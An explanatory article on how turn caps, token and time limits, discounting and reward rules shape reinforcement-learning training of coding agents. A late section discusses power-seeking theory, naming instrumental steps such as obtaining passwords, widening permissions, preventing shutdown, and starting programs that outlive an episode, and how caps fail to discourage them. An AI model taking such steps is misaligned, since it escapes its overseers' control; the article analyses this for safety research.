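# Turn caps and step limits in reinforcement learning for coding and tool-using agents

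## How coding agents are trained and where the limits apply

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and gets the results back as text. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Training systems limit how long each attempt can run. The most visible limit is the turn cap, the maximum number of turns in one attempt. In each turn, the model writes a message or tool call and the environment responds. An attempt that reaches the cap before the agent submits its work usually receives no reward.

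Under a turn cap, reading ten more files, installing a missing package or running the whole test suite uses up turns that the agent may need later. A person with a deadline weighs such steps against the time left. It is less clear whether agents learn to do the same. This depends on details of training that are easy to overlook, such as what counts as finishing and whether the agent can tell what the limit is.

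### One episode, from bug report to hidden tests

Most published work trains agents on repository repair, using bugs that somebody reported and fixed in open-source projects. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the Xiaomi MiMo Team, gives an example from the web framework Django, where a form field called MultiValueField ignored which of its subfields were mandatory. The agent gets a description of the problem, called the issue, and the code from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests that will decide whether its own version works.

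An episode is one attempt at such a task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, runs commands and enforces limits. It begins an episode by starting a container, an isolated environment that holds the repository and everything the code needs to run. In *SWE-Master*, an openly documented training pipeline for coding agents (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the full history at each step, which contains the issue, every action so far and every result. The model then produces some reasoning and a tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the output to the history. These steps repeat until the agent calls a submit tool or reaches the maximum number of steps.

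Besides the submit tool, their agent has a shell and a file editor. The agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) also has a search tool. On the Django bug, an agent might search for the class, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the fault, change the code and run the script again. That is five turns if nothing goes wrong. When Song and colleagues collected attempts by two teacher models on four sets of repair tasks, most of the solved episodes took between 20 and 60 turns, and the success rate fell as episodes got longer.

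Some harnesses require the agent to submit its work as a separate step, using an exact command. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), whose method adapts the harness while the model trains, a tool writes the agent's changes to a patch file. The episode continues after that, and to finish, the agent must run a separate shell command that prints a fixed phrase followed by the patch. A submission on the last permitted turn counts. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe for small coding models, also requires an exact phrase, and in training a command that gets it slightly wrong ends the episode with a score of zero.

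After submission, the system applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the hidden tests. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026), an engineering note, describes a second container used only for this step. The tests include fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the patch and should still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Together AI also gives 0 if the tests take more than five minutes, a tighter limit than the official benchmark's thirty minutes.

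An agent whose patch passes nine out of ten tests gets a reward of 0. Intermediate steps, such as finding the right file or writing a good reproduction script, earn no reward either. Other kinds of task can give partial credit. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to repair scientific simulation code and grades each repair on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also gives the score only after the episode ends.

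### From one score to a hundred turns

The training algorithm has to turn that single score into an adjustment for every token, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. It works by comparison. For each task the system samples a group of G episodes, scores them all, and gives episode i the advantage

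A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G

which is the episode's own reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose eight episodes attempt the Django bug and two succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

The algorithm then applies this one number to every token the model wrote in the episode. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The update excludes tool output because the model did not write it. This method does not distinguish useful steps from unhelpful ones within an episode. A pointless search on turn 3 of a successful episode gets the same +0.75 as the decisive edit on turn 30, and a careful reproduction script in a failed episode gets the same −0.25 as the mistake that caused the failure.

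Published versions differ slightly. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues leave this division out, as do Geng and colleagues, who argue that it would inflate isolated successes. Song and colleagues compare each episode with the average of the *other* episodes in its group, which only multiplies the advantage above by G/(G − 1).

How the algorithm averages the loss over tokens matters more when episodes are long. Liu and colleagues average over all tokens in the batch, so an episode of 100 turns carries far more weight than one of 5. When they instead averaged within each episode first, which gives every episode equal weight, their model's solve rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of repository repairs.

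If all eight episodes fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. Early in one run by Liu and colleagues, 51.6% of episodes fell into such groups, and 35.0% fell into groups where every attempt had failed. So a limit that cuts off the only episode that would have succeeded removes the training signal from the whole group.

The return, which is the total reward that an action leads to, is normally not discounted. Textbook methods often multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a success 100 turns away would be worth about 0.37 and a success 20 turns away about 0.82, so the agent would have a reason to finish quickly. The advantage formula has no such factor. Under a cap of 100 turns, a correct patch earns a reward of 1 whether the agent submits it on turn 20 or turn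 99, so extra turns don't reduce the reward unless the agent runs out of them.

Some developers have tried penalizing long episodes in the reward. The MiMo Team reduces the reward for successful episodes that run much longer than other successes on the same task, but only on tasks the model solves often enough. Liu and colleagues tried a penalty on turns and on the tokens the agent reads. Their model reached 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 250 updates, then fell to 20.3% by update 350. Their final recipe has no length penalty.

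### Which limit stops the episode

The turn cap is one of several limits that can end an episode without a submission. The context limit counts every token in the history, including the issue, the model's own text and all tool output. A single command that prints a long log can use as much context as ten turns with short outputs. A limit on tokens per reply cuts off a single message, possibly in the middle of a tool call. A wall-clock limit counts elapsed time, including time spent waiting for a slow test suite or a busy server. Harnesses usually also stop individual commands that take too long (Liu and colleagues set the limit at 60 seconds), but this doesn't necessarily end the episode.

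These limits interact, so the turn cap alone can be misleading. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, sets a cap of 300 turns. It also allows at most 1,024 generated tokens per turn and 16,384 per episode, and the episode's token total is the effective limit. An agent that used its full allowance on every turn would run out after 16 turns. To reach turn 300, it would have to average about 55 tokens a turn, which leaves room for a short command and hardly any reasoning.

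The opposite is true for Tang and colleagues, who cap training episodes at 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of context. Under their plain GRPO baseline, the average episode took 52 turns and about 32,000 tokens. Unless that token count omits tool output, the turn cap was much tighter than the token cap, and a large share of episodes must have ended at or near 60 turns.

The table below lists published limits on a single training episode. The longest time limits come from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026), which trained an open NVIDIA model separately on several kinds of task. The settings for that model's predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super, come from NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*. Two more entries come from *Li²SAO* (2026), which proposes a variant of the training algorithm, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training data for agents.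 The last column divides the context limit by the turn cap, which gives the average context available per turn if the agent uses all its turns.

| Source | Task | Turn cap | Token limits | Time limit | Context per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Chen | Questions about documents | 20 | 258,048 context; 32,768 per reply | Soft notice, then drop | 12,900 |
| Mehta and Chen | Reading charts | 50 | 258,048 context; 32,768 per reply | Guard against hangs only | 5,160 |
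| Tang and colleagues | Repository repair | 60 | 65,536 context | – | 1,090 |
| Liu and colleagues | Repository repair | 100 | 131,072 in total; 32,768 per reply | 5,400 s | 1,310 |
| Song and colleagues | Repository repair | 150 | 108K context | 5,400 s | 720 |
| NVIDIA | Repository repair | 200 | 196,608 in total | 3,600 s | 980 |
| Mehta and Chen | Office work through tools | 200 | 258,048 context; 32,768 per reply | 10,800 s | 1,290 |
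| Mehta and Chen | Repository changes | 250 | 258,048 context; 32,768 per reply | 18,000 s | 1,030 |
| *Li²SAO* | Software engineering | 300 | 128K context, with compression | 3,600 s | – |
| *ThunderSync* | Tasks in a shell | 300 | 131,072 context; 16,384 generated; 1,024 per reply | 120 s per command | 440 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Tasks in a shell | None | – | 1,800 s | – |

The repository tasks have caps of 60 to 250 turns and allow about 720 to 1,310 tokens of context per turn. Developers who allow more turns tend to allow more context too. It is less clear why some set larger limits than others. The date alone does not explain it, because Song and colleagues allowed 150 turns in February 2026 and Tang and colleagues allowed 60 in October. Hardware probably plays a part, since Tang and colleagues trained on 8 GPUs and NVIDIA's recipe calls for 512. NVIDIA's own limit has also changed: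 its February note gave a maximum of 100 turns per training episode, half of what its recipe for Nemotron 3 Super allows. Evaluation limits are often looser than any of these training limits.

By default, the agent could in principle count its earlier turns from the history, but it would not know the limit. Song and colleagues' environment adds a line at the end of every turn with the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining. They adopted this because earlier work had found that agents plan better when they know their budget. Tang and colleagues had a model redesign their harness during training, and it added reminders to save some turns for checking and submission.

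Context use is harder to track, because the agent cannot tell how much output a command will produce before running it. Mehta and Chen's tool-use agent gets a notice to wrap up when its context is nearly full. *Li²SAO* compresses the history to keep long episodes within the window. *ThunderSync* leaves the history unchanged and ends the attempt when the context is full.

The time limit is the hardest for an agent to see. An agent with a shell can check the time but not the deadline, and how far it gets in an hour depends partly on how quickly the servers respond. An episode can time out because too many others are sharing its machine, whereas an agent reaches a turn cap only through its own actions.

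### Why training systems cut episodes off

The most obvious reason for these limits is compute, and GRPO multiplies the amount needed because it runs a group of episodes for every task. Tang and colleagues say they kept their training budget short to save compute, and cite evidence that shorter episodes can also make training more stable. Their GRPO baseline ran 8 episodes on each of 46 tasks per model update, for a total of 16,928 episodes. Xiaomi's MiMo Team trains at a much larger scale, with 16 episodes on each of 1,568 tasks per update, or about 25,000 episodes. Each batch contains 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, an average of more than 100,000 per episode.

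Producing the episodes takes 43.8% of the computing for the larger of the two MiMo models, about as much as updating the model. Their share of the running time can be much higher. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on scheduling such workloads, reports that episodes took 81.8% of the running time when training an 8-billion-parameter model on repository repair, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to them as to the updates. The update can also take longer than the episodes. In a representative step of Geng and colleagues' training, the update took 2,069 of 3,210 seconds and the episodes took 751.

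Each episode also needs a live container. NVIDIA's February note estimates one processor core per episode, so a typical experiment with 512 episodes needs about 512 cores. NVIDIA's fastest training step on repository repair took around 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other training environments, so it now trains on repository repair in a separate stage. Together AI at one point ran thousands of containers at once, which crashed the program that managed them.

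Long episodes also take up a lot of memory. To write the next token, a language model keeps stored intermediate results for the tokens already in the history, known as the key-value cache, which grows with every turn. According to *WAR* (2026), another scheduling paper, the server then has to run fewer episodes side by side, or push some out and later recompute their history. Long episodes strain the training step as well. Before the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues removed solved episodes of more than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, which made up only 5% of the solved ones but carried a disproportionate risk of exhausting memory. Ordinary memory can run out too. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on that model, a runaway process started by one agent can use up the memory of a whole machine, because the containers there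 share it.

The remaining reason comes from the GRPO formula, which calculates each episode's advantage by comparing it with the group's average. That average can't be computed until the slowest episode ends, so in a group of eight, seven finished episodes may have to wait for the last one. In synchronous training, the model is updated only after the whole batch is complete, so one slow episode also delays the update. *WAR* cites a measurement in which the longest response in a batch was tens of times longer than the median.

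Asynchronous training avoids the idle time by letting new episodes run while the model updates, but episodes can become stale. An episode that began several updates ago records the behaviour of a model that has since changed, and beyond some age it is a poor guide to how the current model should change. Liu and colleagues therefore set an age limit, initially four updates, and dropped a whole group of episodes when the slowest one exceeded it.

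They report that a few slow episodes then led to much wasted work. Six inference engines, the servers that run the model, were producing episodes, and the system assigned them requests without regard to load. One engine ended up with 186 requests at once while the others had 8. The share of history that the overloaded engine could reuse from its cache fell from 96% to 57%, which slowed it further. Groups with episodes on that engine exceeded the age limit, and the system was discarding 27 episodes per update.

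Liu and colleagues then resumed the run from update 200 with one change. They sent each new group to the least busy engine and capped how many episodes an engine could hold. The number of lost episodes fell to 0.8 per update. The time per update dropped from 22 minutes to 11.6, nearly all because the trainer spent less time waiting.

The cause in that case was a queue, not the agents' behavior. But an episode that is slow because it takes very many turns has the same effect, and in a group of eight it can cause the other seven usable episodes to be lost too. A turn cap limits how many episodes are lost this way.

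Another remedy is to raise the age limit. In other runs, Liu and colleagues raised it from four updates to eight, and the share of episodes lost to staleness fell from 1.8% to 0.1% with no clear change in accuracy. The MiMo Team pauses unfinished episodes when a batch is full and resumes them in the next phase, which requires recomputing the cached history under the new weights. A long episode can then continue past an update without delaying it. Episodes still have a length limit, and some in the team's coding runs reached it.

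## Why a turn cap changes what it pays to do

A turn cap makes each task a finite-horizon problem, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a task that lasts for a fixed number of steps. A coding agent can still stop earlier by submitting. Under a cap, the best next action depends on how many turns remain as well as on the state of the work. Suppose two agents have the same half-tested patch and test output. The one with 40 turns left may do best to keep testing, while the one with a single turn left should submit.

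### Working backwards from the last turn

Backward induction finds the best action for every situation by starting from the end of the episode. Let V(s, n) be the highest chance of success the agent can achieve from situation s with n turns left, where s covers the state of the repository and everything the agent has learned about it. If no turns remain and the agent hasn't submitted, V(s, 0) = 0. With one turn left, the only useful action is to submit, so V(s, 1) is the chance that the current patch passes. For larger n, the agent either submits now or takes some other action a and continues with one turn fewer:

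V(s, n) = max { chance that the current patch passes, max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, n − 1) }

The sum is over the situations s′ that the action might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The values with one turn left determine those with two turns left, and so on up to the cap. A real repository has far too many situations for anyone to do this calculation, so it only defines the best policy, which training is meant to approximate by trial and error.

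The formula has no penalty for using turns, so a correct patch earns as much on turn 59 of 60 as on turn 10. But each turn used leaves the agent with one fewer, which lowers its chance of success by V(s, n) − V(s, n − 1). This difference can be zero for long stretches and then suddenly become large.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, set up the problem the same way for language-model agents. They pair the environment's state with a remaining budget and subtract from the budget what each action uses, including the action of declaring the task complete. They don't discount the reward, so, as they point out, any pressure to finish early comes from the budget and the penalties for exceeding it.

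### When building a test environment is worth it

Suppose an attempt at a fix takes 6 turns and passes the hidden tests with probability 0.5. Submitting takes 1 turn. The repository's own tests don't run yet, and getting them to run takes 12 turns. Once they run, the agent can see whether an attempt has failed and try again. For simplicity, assume that the 6 turns include running the repository's tests, that these tests agree with the hidden tests, and that each attempt's result is independent of the others.

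Without the test environment, the agent needs 7 turns and succeeds half the time. More turns don't help, because it can't tell a good patch from a bad one and a second attempt just replaces one coin toss with another. With the environment in place and n turns left, the chance of success is

W(n) = 0 if n < 7, and otherwise W(n) = 0.5 + 0.5 · W(n − 6)

Half the time the attempt works and the agent submits it. Otherwise, the agent is back where it started with 6 fewer turns, so W(7) = 0.5, W(13) = 0.75 and W(19) = 0.875. Before the setup, the agent should compare 0.5 with W(n − 12).

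| Turns left | Success if it skips setup | Success if it builds the environment first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–18 | 0.5 | 0 | Skip |
| 19–24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No difference |
| 25–30 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Build |
| 31–36 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Build |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Build |

The same 12 turns of setup can make the episode fail, make no difference or nearly double the chance of success. If the agent starts the setup with 18 turns left, it has 6 left afterwards, which is enough to write a fix but not to submit it. Half the time, the agent would have a correct patch but receive no reward.

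Timing within an episode also matters. If an agent with a cap of 60 turns spends the first 40 reading code, it has 20 left, which is too few for setting up the environment to help. Setup helps most at the start, when the agent knows least about whether it will need it.

Real setups also take an unpredictable number of turns. Suppose the agent has 25 turns left, and the setup takes 12 turns half the time and 20 the other half. If the agent always finishes the setup, it succeeds with probability 0.375, which is worse than skipping it. If it instead abandons the setup when the environment still isn't working after 12 turns, it has 13 turns left for a direct attempt. Its overall chance of success is then 0.625, the best of the three. To use this strategy, the agent has to keep track of the remaining turns while it works.

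### A discount factor charges for every turn

With a discount factor γ below 1, each turn before success lowers the return, even when the agent can't run out of turns. If the example above used discounting instead of a cap, skipping the setup would be worth 0.5γ⁷. With the setup, success arrives after 19, 25, 31 or more turns, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. At γ = 0.99, doing the setup is worth 0.78 and skipping it 0.47, but at γ = 0.95, doing it is worth 0.30 and skipping it 0.35. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.96.

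Under discounting alone, whether an agent should build this environment doesn't depend on the current turn. With γ = 0.95, it should never build it, no matter how many turns it has. Under a turn cap, building the environment is worthwhile early in an episode but not near the end, when too few turns remain to benefit from it.

GRPO can't easily use a discount, because it treats the whole interaction as one action with one score. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) therefore used a different algorithm to train a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a "higher" or "lower" hint after each guess. The best strategy is binary search, which takes about 5.6 turns (log₂ 50). With smaller discount factors, the model took fewer turns and moved closer to binary search. According to *GEM*, developers using GRPO tune the turn cap instead of a discount when they want efficient agents.

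The cap is a poor substitute because lowering it from 60 to 20 turns in the setup example makes the setup useless without giving the agent any reason to do it faster.

Discounting can also hurt performance on tasks where the slow route is the right one. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps, and rewarded each turn for the progress it made. Discounting these rewards shortened the episodes, but the agents also completed fewer hard tasks. With the largest model, the earlier method GiGPO, trained on the same progress rewards with its default discount of 0.95, completed 57.0% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75.0% for plain GRPO. Ma, Zhu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount factor. Their own undiscounted method completed 78.7%.

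Milder discounts change the incentives less. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains research agents, uses a discount factor of 0.995 and compares a success in 5 steps with one in 20. By its formula, the third step's reward is 0.99 in the short episode and 0.92 in the long one. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied the factor from 0.5 to 1 and found that agents took more steps as it rose and explored too much when it was near 1. But its discount also scales a reward for exploring, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for delay.

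Few researchers have explored discounts in training language models, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). In most systems, then, only the limits and any explicit length penalties give the agent a reason to finish sooner, as a discount would.

### An agent that cannot see the limit

The policy in the table requires the agent to know how many turns it has left. Suppose the same repository comes up under a cap of 15 half the time and a cap of 60 the other half, and the agent can't tell which. It succeeds with probability 0.496 if it always builds the environment and 0.5 if it never does. An agent that could see the cap would build only under the longer one and succeed with probability 0.746. More training can't get the first agent to 0.746, because it has to make the same choice under both caps.

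Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, before language-model agents existed. They argue that when the limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the environment's state. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't distinguish situations that differ only in how much is left. This is called state aliasing, and it makes the cut-off seem random to the agent.

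Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every further step, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent can learn this plan if it sees the time, but otherwise it can do no better than always staying in A.

Another example is closer to coding, since the only reward comes at the end. A car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The car should wait when it has plenty of time and start to overtake as time runs out. The agents that saw the remaining time learned to make this switch. The agents that didn't see it learned a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking for each position, and different training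 runs settled on different mixes.

Pardo and colleagues also compared agents that could see the remaining time with agents that couldn't, on 19 simulated control tasks, mostly walking and balancing. Seeing the time significantly improved performance and stability. Part of that gain doesn't carry over to GRPO, because it came from fixing a problem GRPO doesn't have. Their training algorithm learned to predict future reward from each state, and hidden time limits corrupted those predictions, while GRPO makes no such predictions and uses only the final score. But Pardo and colleagues note that even methods without these predictions can't learn the best policy in cases like the two-state trap when the remaining time is hidden.

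They make an exception for limits that never change, because an agent that knows how much time has passed then has all the information it needs. So a coding agent trained under a constant cap of 60 turns doesn't need a message about the cap if it can tell which turn it is on. It could learn from experience that episodes without a submission by turn 60 earn nothing.

All of this assumes that the limit is a real part of the task. Often it's only there to make training cheaper, and the developers would be happy for the finished agent to work for longer. Pardo and colleagues recommend a different treatment for this case. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function, an estimate v(s) of the future reward from situation s. After each step with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous situation towards a target:

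- r, if the episode has really ended
- r + γ · v(s′), if the episode continues from the new situation s′

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" describes a common mistake in handling episodes that a time limit cuts short. The learning target for the last step includes only the reward received at that step, as if no further reward were available. The paper's correction is to add the agent's own estimate of the reward it would have earned had the episode continued, which is called bootstrapping. With this change, an agent that practised hopping in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million.

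If a coding agent is cut off on turn 60 with a good patch it hasn't submitted, treating the cut-off as a failure scores the episode 0. Bootstrapping would instead score it at the estimated chance of success, perhaps 0.9. GRPO has no value function, so it can't bootstrap, and developers who use it need another rule for unfinished episodes. Bootstrapping also requires reliable estimates, and it isn't clear that a value function could accurately estimate the chance of success for a half-finished repair, since even a nearly complete patch may fail one hidden test.

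### How much a transcript reveals about time

A language model has an advantage over the agents in those experiments because it can usually count its earlier turns in the history. If the cap is constant or the prompt states it, the model can also work out how many turns remain.

Some harnesses remove this information. In the web-browsing setup in *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model sees only its previous response and the previous screenshot, so it can't count turns unless it keeps a tally in its notes. Compressing the history of a long coding episode can have the same effect.

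Clock time is much harder to infer. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) notes that a model can observe how many tokens it has received but not how long somebody took to write them. It could estimate how long its own text took to produce only if it knew its speed. By the same reasoning, twenty lines of test output look the same whether the tests ran for two seconds or four minutes, unless the harness prints the duration. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with tool calls and found that they often failed to account for the time that passed between messages.

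*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared turn limits with clock limits. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job offer. With limits of 5 to 9 turns, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. With limits of 240 to 360 seconds, stated once at the start, they reached a deal in 4%. Stating the remaining seconds in each message raised the rate to 32%.

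So models can handle a turn limit much better than a time limit. But counting to 9 in a short conversation is far easier than counting to 150 across 100,000 tokens of code and logs, and the negotiation results don't show that models can do the harder task.

Models seem to have some trouble acting on the time left, as well as tracking it. Repeated messages that the deadline was approaching, without numbers, led to more deals than the exact countdown did. When Sehgal and colleagues told the models to estimate the remaining time themselves, GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better than with the countdown (35.7% against 23.7%), but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. Researchers have also tested more directly whether agents can learn to act on a budget, by training them with it stated at every turn.

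### Dividing by length is a separate pressure

Agents may produce long episodes because of how the training algorithm weights tokens, independent of the incentives a cap creates. The original GRPO divides each episode's contribution to the update by its length, so each token in an episode i of length L_i gets a weight of A_i / L_i, where A_i is the episode's advantage.

In the earlier group of eight episodes with two successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If turns are about equally long, a failure after 5 turns gets −0.05 per turn and a failure after 60 turns gets about −0.004, so training discourages the actions in the long failure much less. Among successes, the bias favors shorter episodes. A success in 10 turns gets +0.075 per turn and one in 50 turns gets +0.015.

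Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias in models that answer maths questions in a single reply. The division favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. When they divided by a constant instead of the length, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, incorrect answers became much shorter without a loss in performance. They also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of another algorithm, PPO, whose published formula doesn't contain it.

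A cap makes the effect stronger because the episodes it cuts off are the longest failures. Bai and colleagues tested this with web agents under caps of 10, 20 or 30 steps, depending on task difficulty. Most failures came from running out of steps rather than from clearly wrong actions. At the start of training, failures averaged 12.5 steps and successes 5.1, so dividing by the number of steps weakened the penalty on failures by a factor of about 2.4.

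They then trained with a constant divisor of 10 under the same caps. The success rate hardly changed, but the agents took fewer steps and wrote less at each one. With the original divisor, replies grew by about a third as the agents kept adding entries to their running notes. An instruction to keep the notes short didn't stop this, and doubling the caps made it worse. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern appeared in both models they trained.

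Removing the division gives long episodes more total weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure on the same task. If the system treats every turn as a separate training example, the failure supplies 50 of the 64 examples. The average reward over those examples is then 0.22, whereas the average over the two episodes is 0.5. *EviRover* (2026) similarly objects to averaging over tokens because a few very long episodes can dominate an update.

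Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the update from the expected reward, which gives a sum over every token with no division by length. A long episode then has more influence because it contains more decisions. If a few long episodes dominate a batch, the update is noisier, but a larger batch reduces that noise. In coding, the Arctic-SWE team got a better solve rate with the token average than with equal weight per episode. Song and colleagues also train a coding agent with a loss that divides by a constant instead of the episode length.

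A cap changes which behaviour earns the most reward, whereas the divisor changes only how strongly training responds to each episode. If failed episodes get longer during training, the divisor is the first thing to check.

### Horizons and preparation

Building a test environment earns no reward by itself. It is an instrumental step, useful for what it makes possible later. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their developers intend, worry about other instrumental steps, such as obtaining passwords, gaining wider permissions, reserving computing power or preventing a shutdown. These could help with so many goals that an agent might take them whatever its own goal is. The arithmetic is the same as in the setup example. If such a step takes 12 turns and 15 remain, an agent that needs 7 turns to finish its task does worse by taking the step, because it would have only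 3 turns left.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this idea precise. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R is the best achievable discounted reward. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and rescales the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

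The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an action that leads to many later options is no more likely to be best than one that leads to a dead end. At the other extreme, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The best policies then tend to steer towards the larger sets of states where the agent could end up, and to avoid shutdown, because a shutdown state leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

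The theory uses discounting and has no turn caps, so it doesn't give the number of turns an agent needs before preparation is worthwhile. It also concerns optimal policies, and trained models aren't optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions. A short horizon isn't complete protection even in the original theory, because some of the results on keeping options open hold at every discount factor, though only in environments that meet strict conditions.

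A cap on turns within an episode does little to discourage preparation that takes few turns. If finding a password took one turn and raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, it would be worth doing with as few as 8 turns left. A cap also doesn't limit the effects of each turn, so a single command can start a program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. If files, accounts or notes carry over to later episodes, preparation in one episode can help in another. Training that scores each episode separately doesn't directly reward this, but that is because of the scoring, not the cap.

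A visible deadline can also give an agent less reason to be careful. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the episode would end before the resulting fall could reduce its reward.

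## Scoring unfinished episodes: zero reward, penalties and forced submission

The examples so far assumed that an episode earns zero reward if the agent doesn't submit before the cap. Some developers choose a different rule. They can subtract a penalty for running out of turns, or grade whatever the repository contains at the cap. Because GRPO compares episodes within a group, the score of an unfinished episode also changes the advantage of every other attempt at the same task.

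### Zero without a valid submission

Under the simplest rule, a wrong patch earns the same 0 as no patch, so an agent on its last turn should submit any patch that has a chance of passing, whether that chance is 0.9 or 0.01. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a pass-or-fail reward encourages agents to submit "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. They argue that an agent in real use should recognise when to abstain.

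In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues use a strict version that they call a gated reward. The agent must submit explicitly. If it runs out of turns or tokens, writes a badly formatted tool call or keeps repeating the same call, the harness ends the episode with a score of zero. These episodes stay in the training batch, so when another attempt in the group succeeds, training makes the actions in the zero-scored episodes less likely.

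They developed the rule with a stress test. They took 160 repair tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection, all of which the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts. They trained on these tasks repeatedly, with 32 tasks per update and five episodes per task, to see whether a training recipe could learn and retain a small set of solvable problems. If training gains success on tasks at rate g and loses it at rate d, the success rate settles at g/(g + d). Liu and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model wouldn't remove this limit.

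Two public recipes, Prime-RL and SkyRL, reached about 70% and then became unstable. Prime-RL didn't penalise malformed calls that the harness helped the agent recover from, and it collapsed by epoch 11 (an epoch is roughly one pass through the 160 tasks). With SkyRL, the share of episodes with a submission dropped at one point from 96% to 61%. The average reward fell to 36.2% at the same time but recovered within two updates.

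The run with the gated reward lasted longer, reaching a plateau of 74.5% before it began to collapse at epoch 42 with formatting problems. The gate inspected tool calls only after a parser had repaired small mistakes in them, so a malformed call could still earn reward. In a test of 13 deliberately malformed turns, 6 passed the gate. When Liu and colleagues also checked the model's raw output, the run no longer collapsed and peaked at 87.3%. Fixes to the training system, such as matching the numerical precision of the software that runs the model and the software that updates it, raised the average late in training to 95.8%. With those fixes but without the check on raw output, the gated run still collapsed.

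The gate combines several rules, so these runs don't isolate the effect of scoring a missing submission zero. But zero scoring is compatible with good results, since training with the full recipe on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%.

For later runs, Liu and colleagues separated unfinished attempts from invalid ones:

| How the episode ends | Score |
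|---|---|
| The agent submits and every test passes | 1 |
| The agent submits and a test fails | 0 |
| The episode reaches the 100-turn cap, or its token, context or time limit | 0 |
| A single reply runs into its own limit of 32,768 tokens | −1 |
| The agent writes a malformed tool call or leaves its reasoning empty | −1 |
| The agent uses the wrong command to submit | −1 |

They reason that an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, and that penalising it further would discourage exploration, whereas a malformed call on turn 3 gives no evidence about whether the model can fix the bug. The −1 also prevents a problem with length penalties, where an agent that stops after two turns could score better than one that works for a hundred turns and fails.

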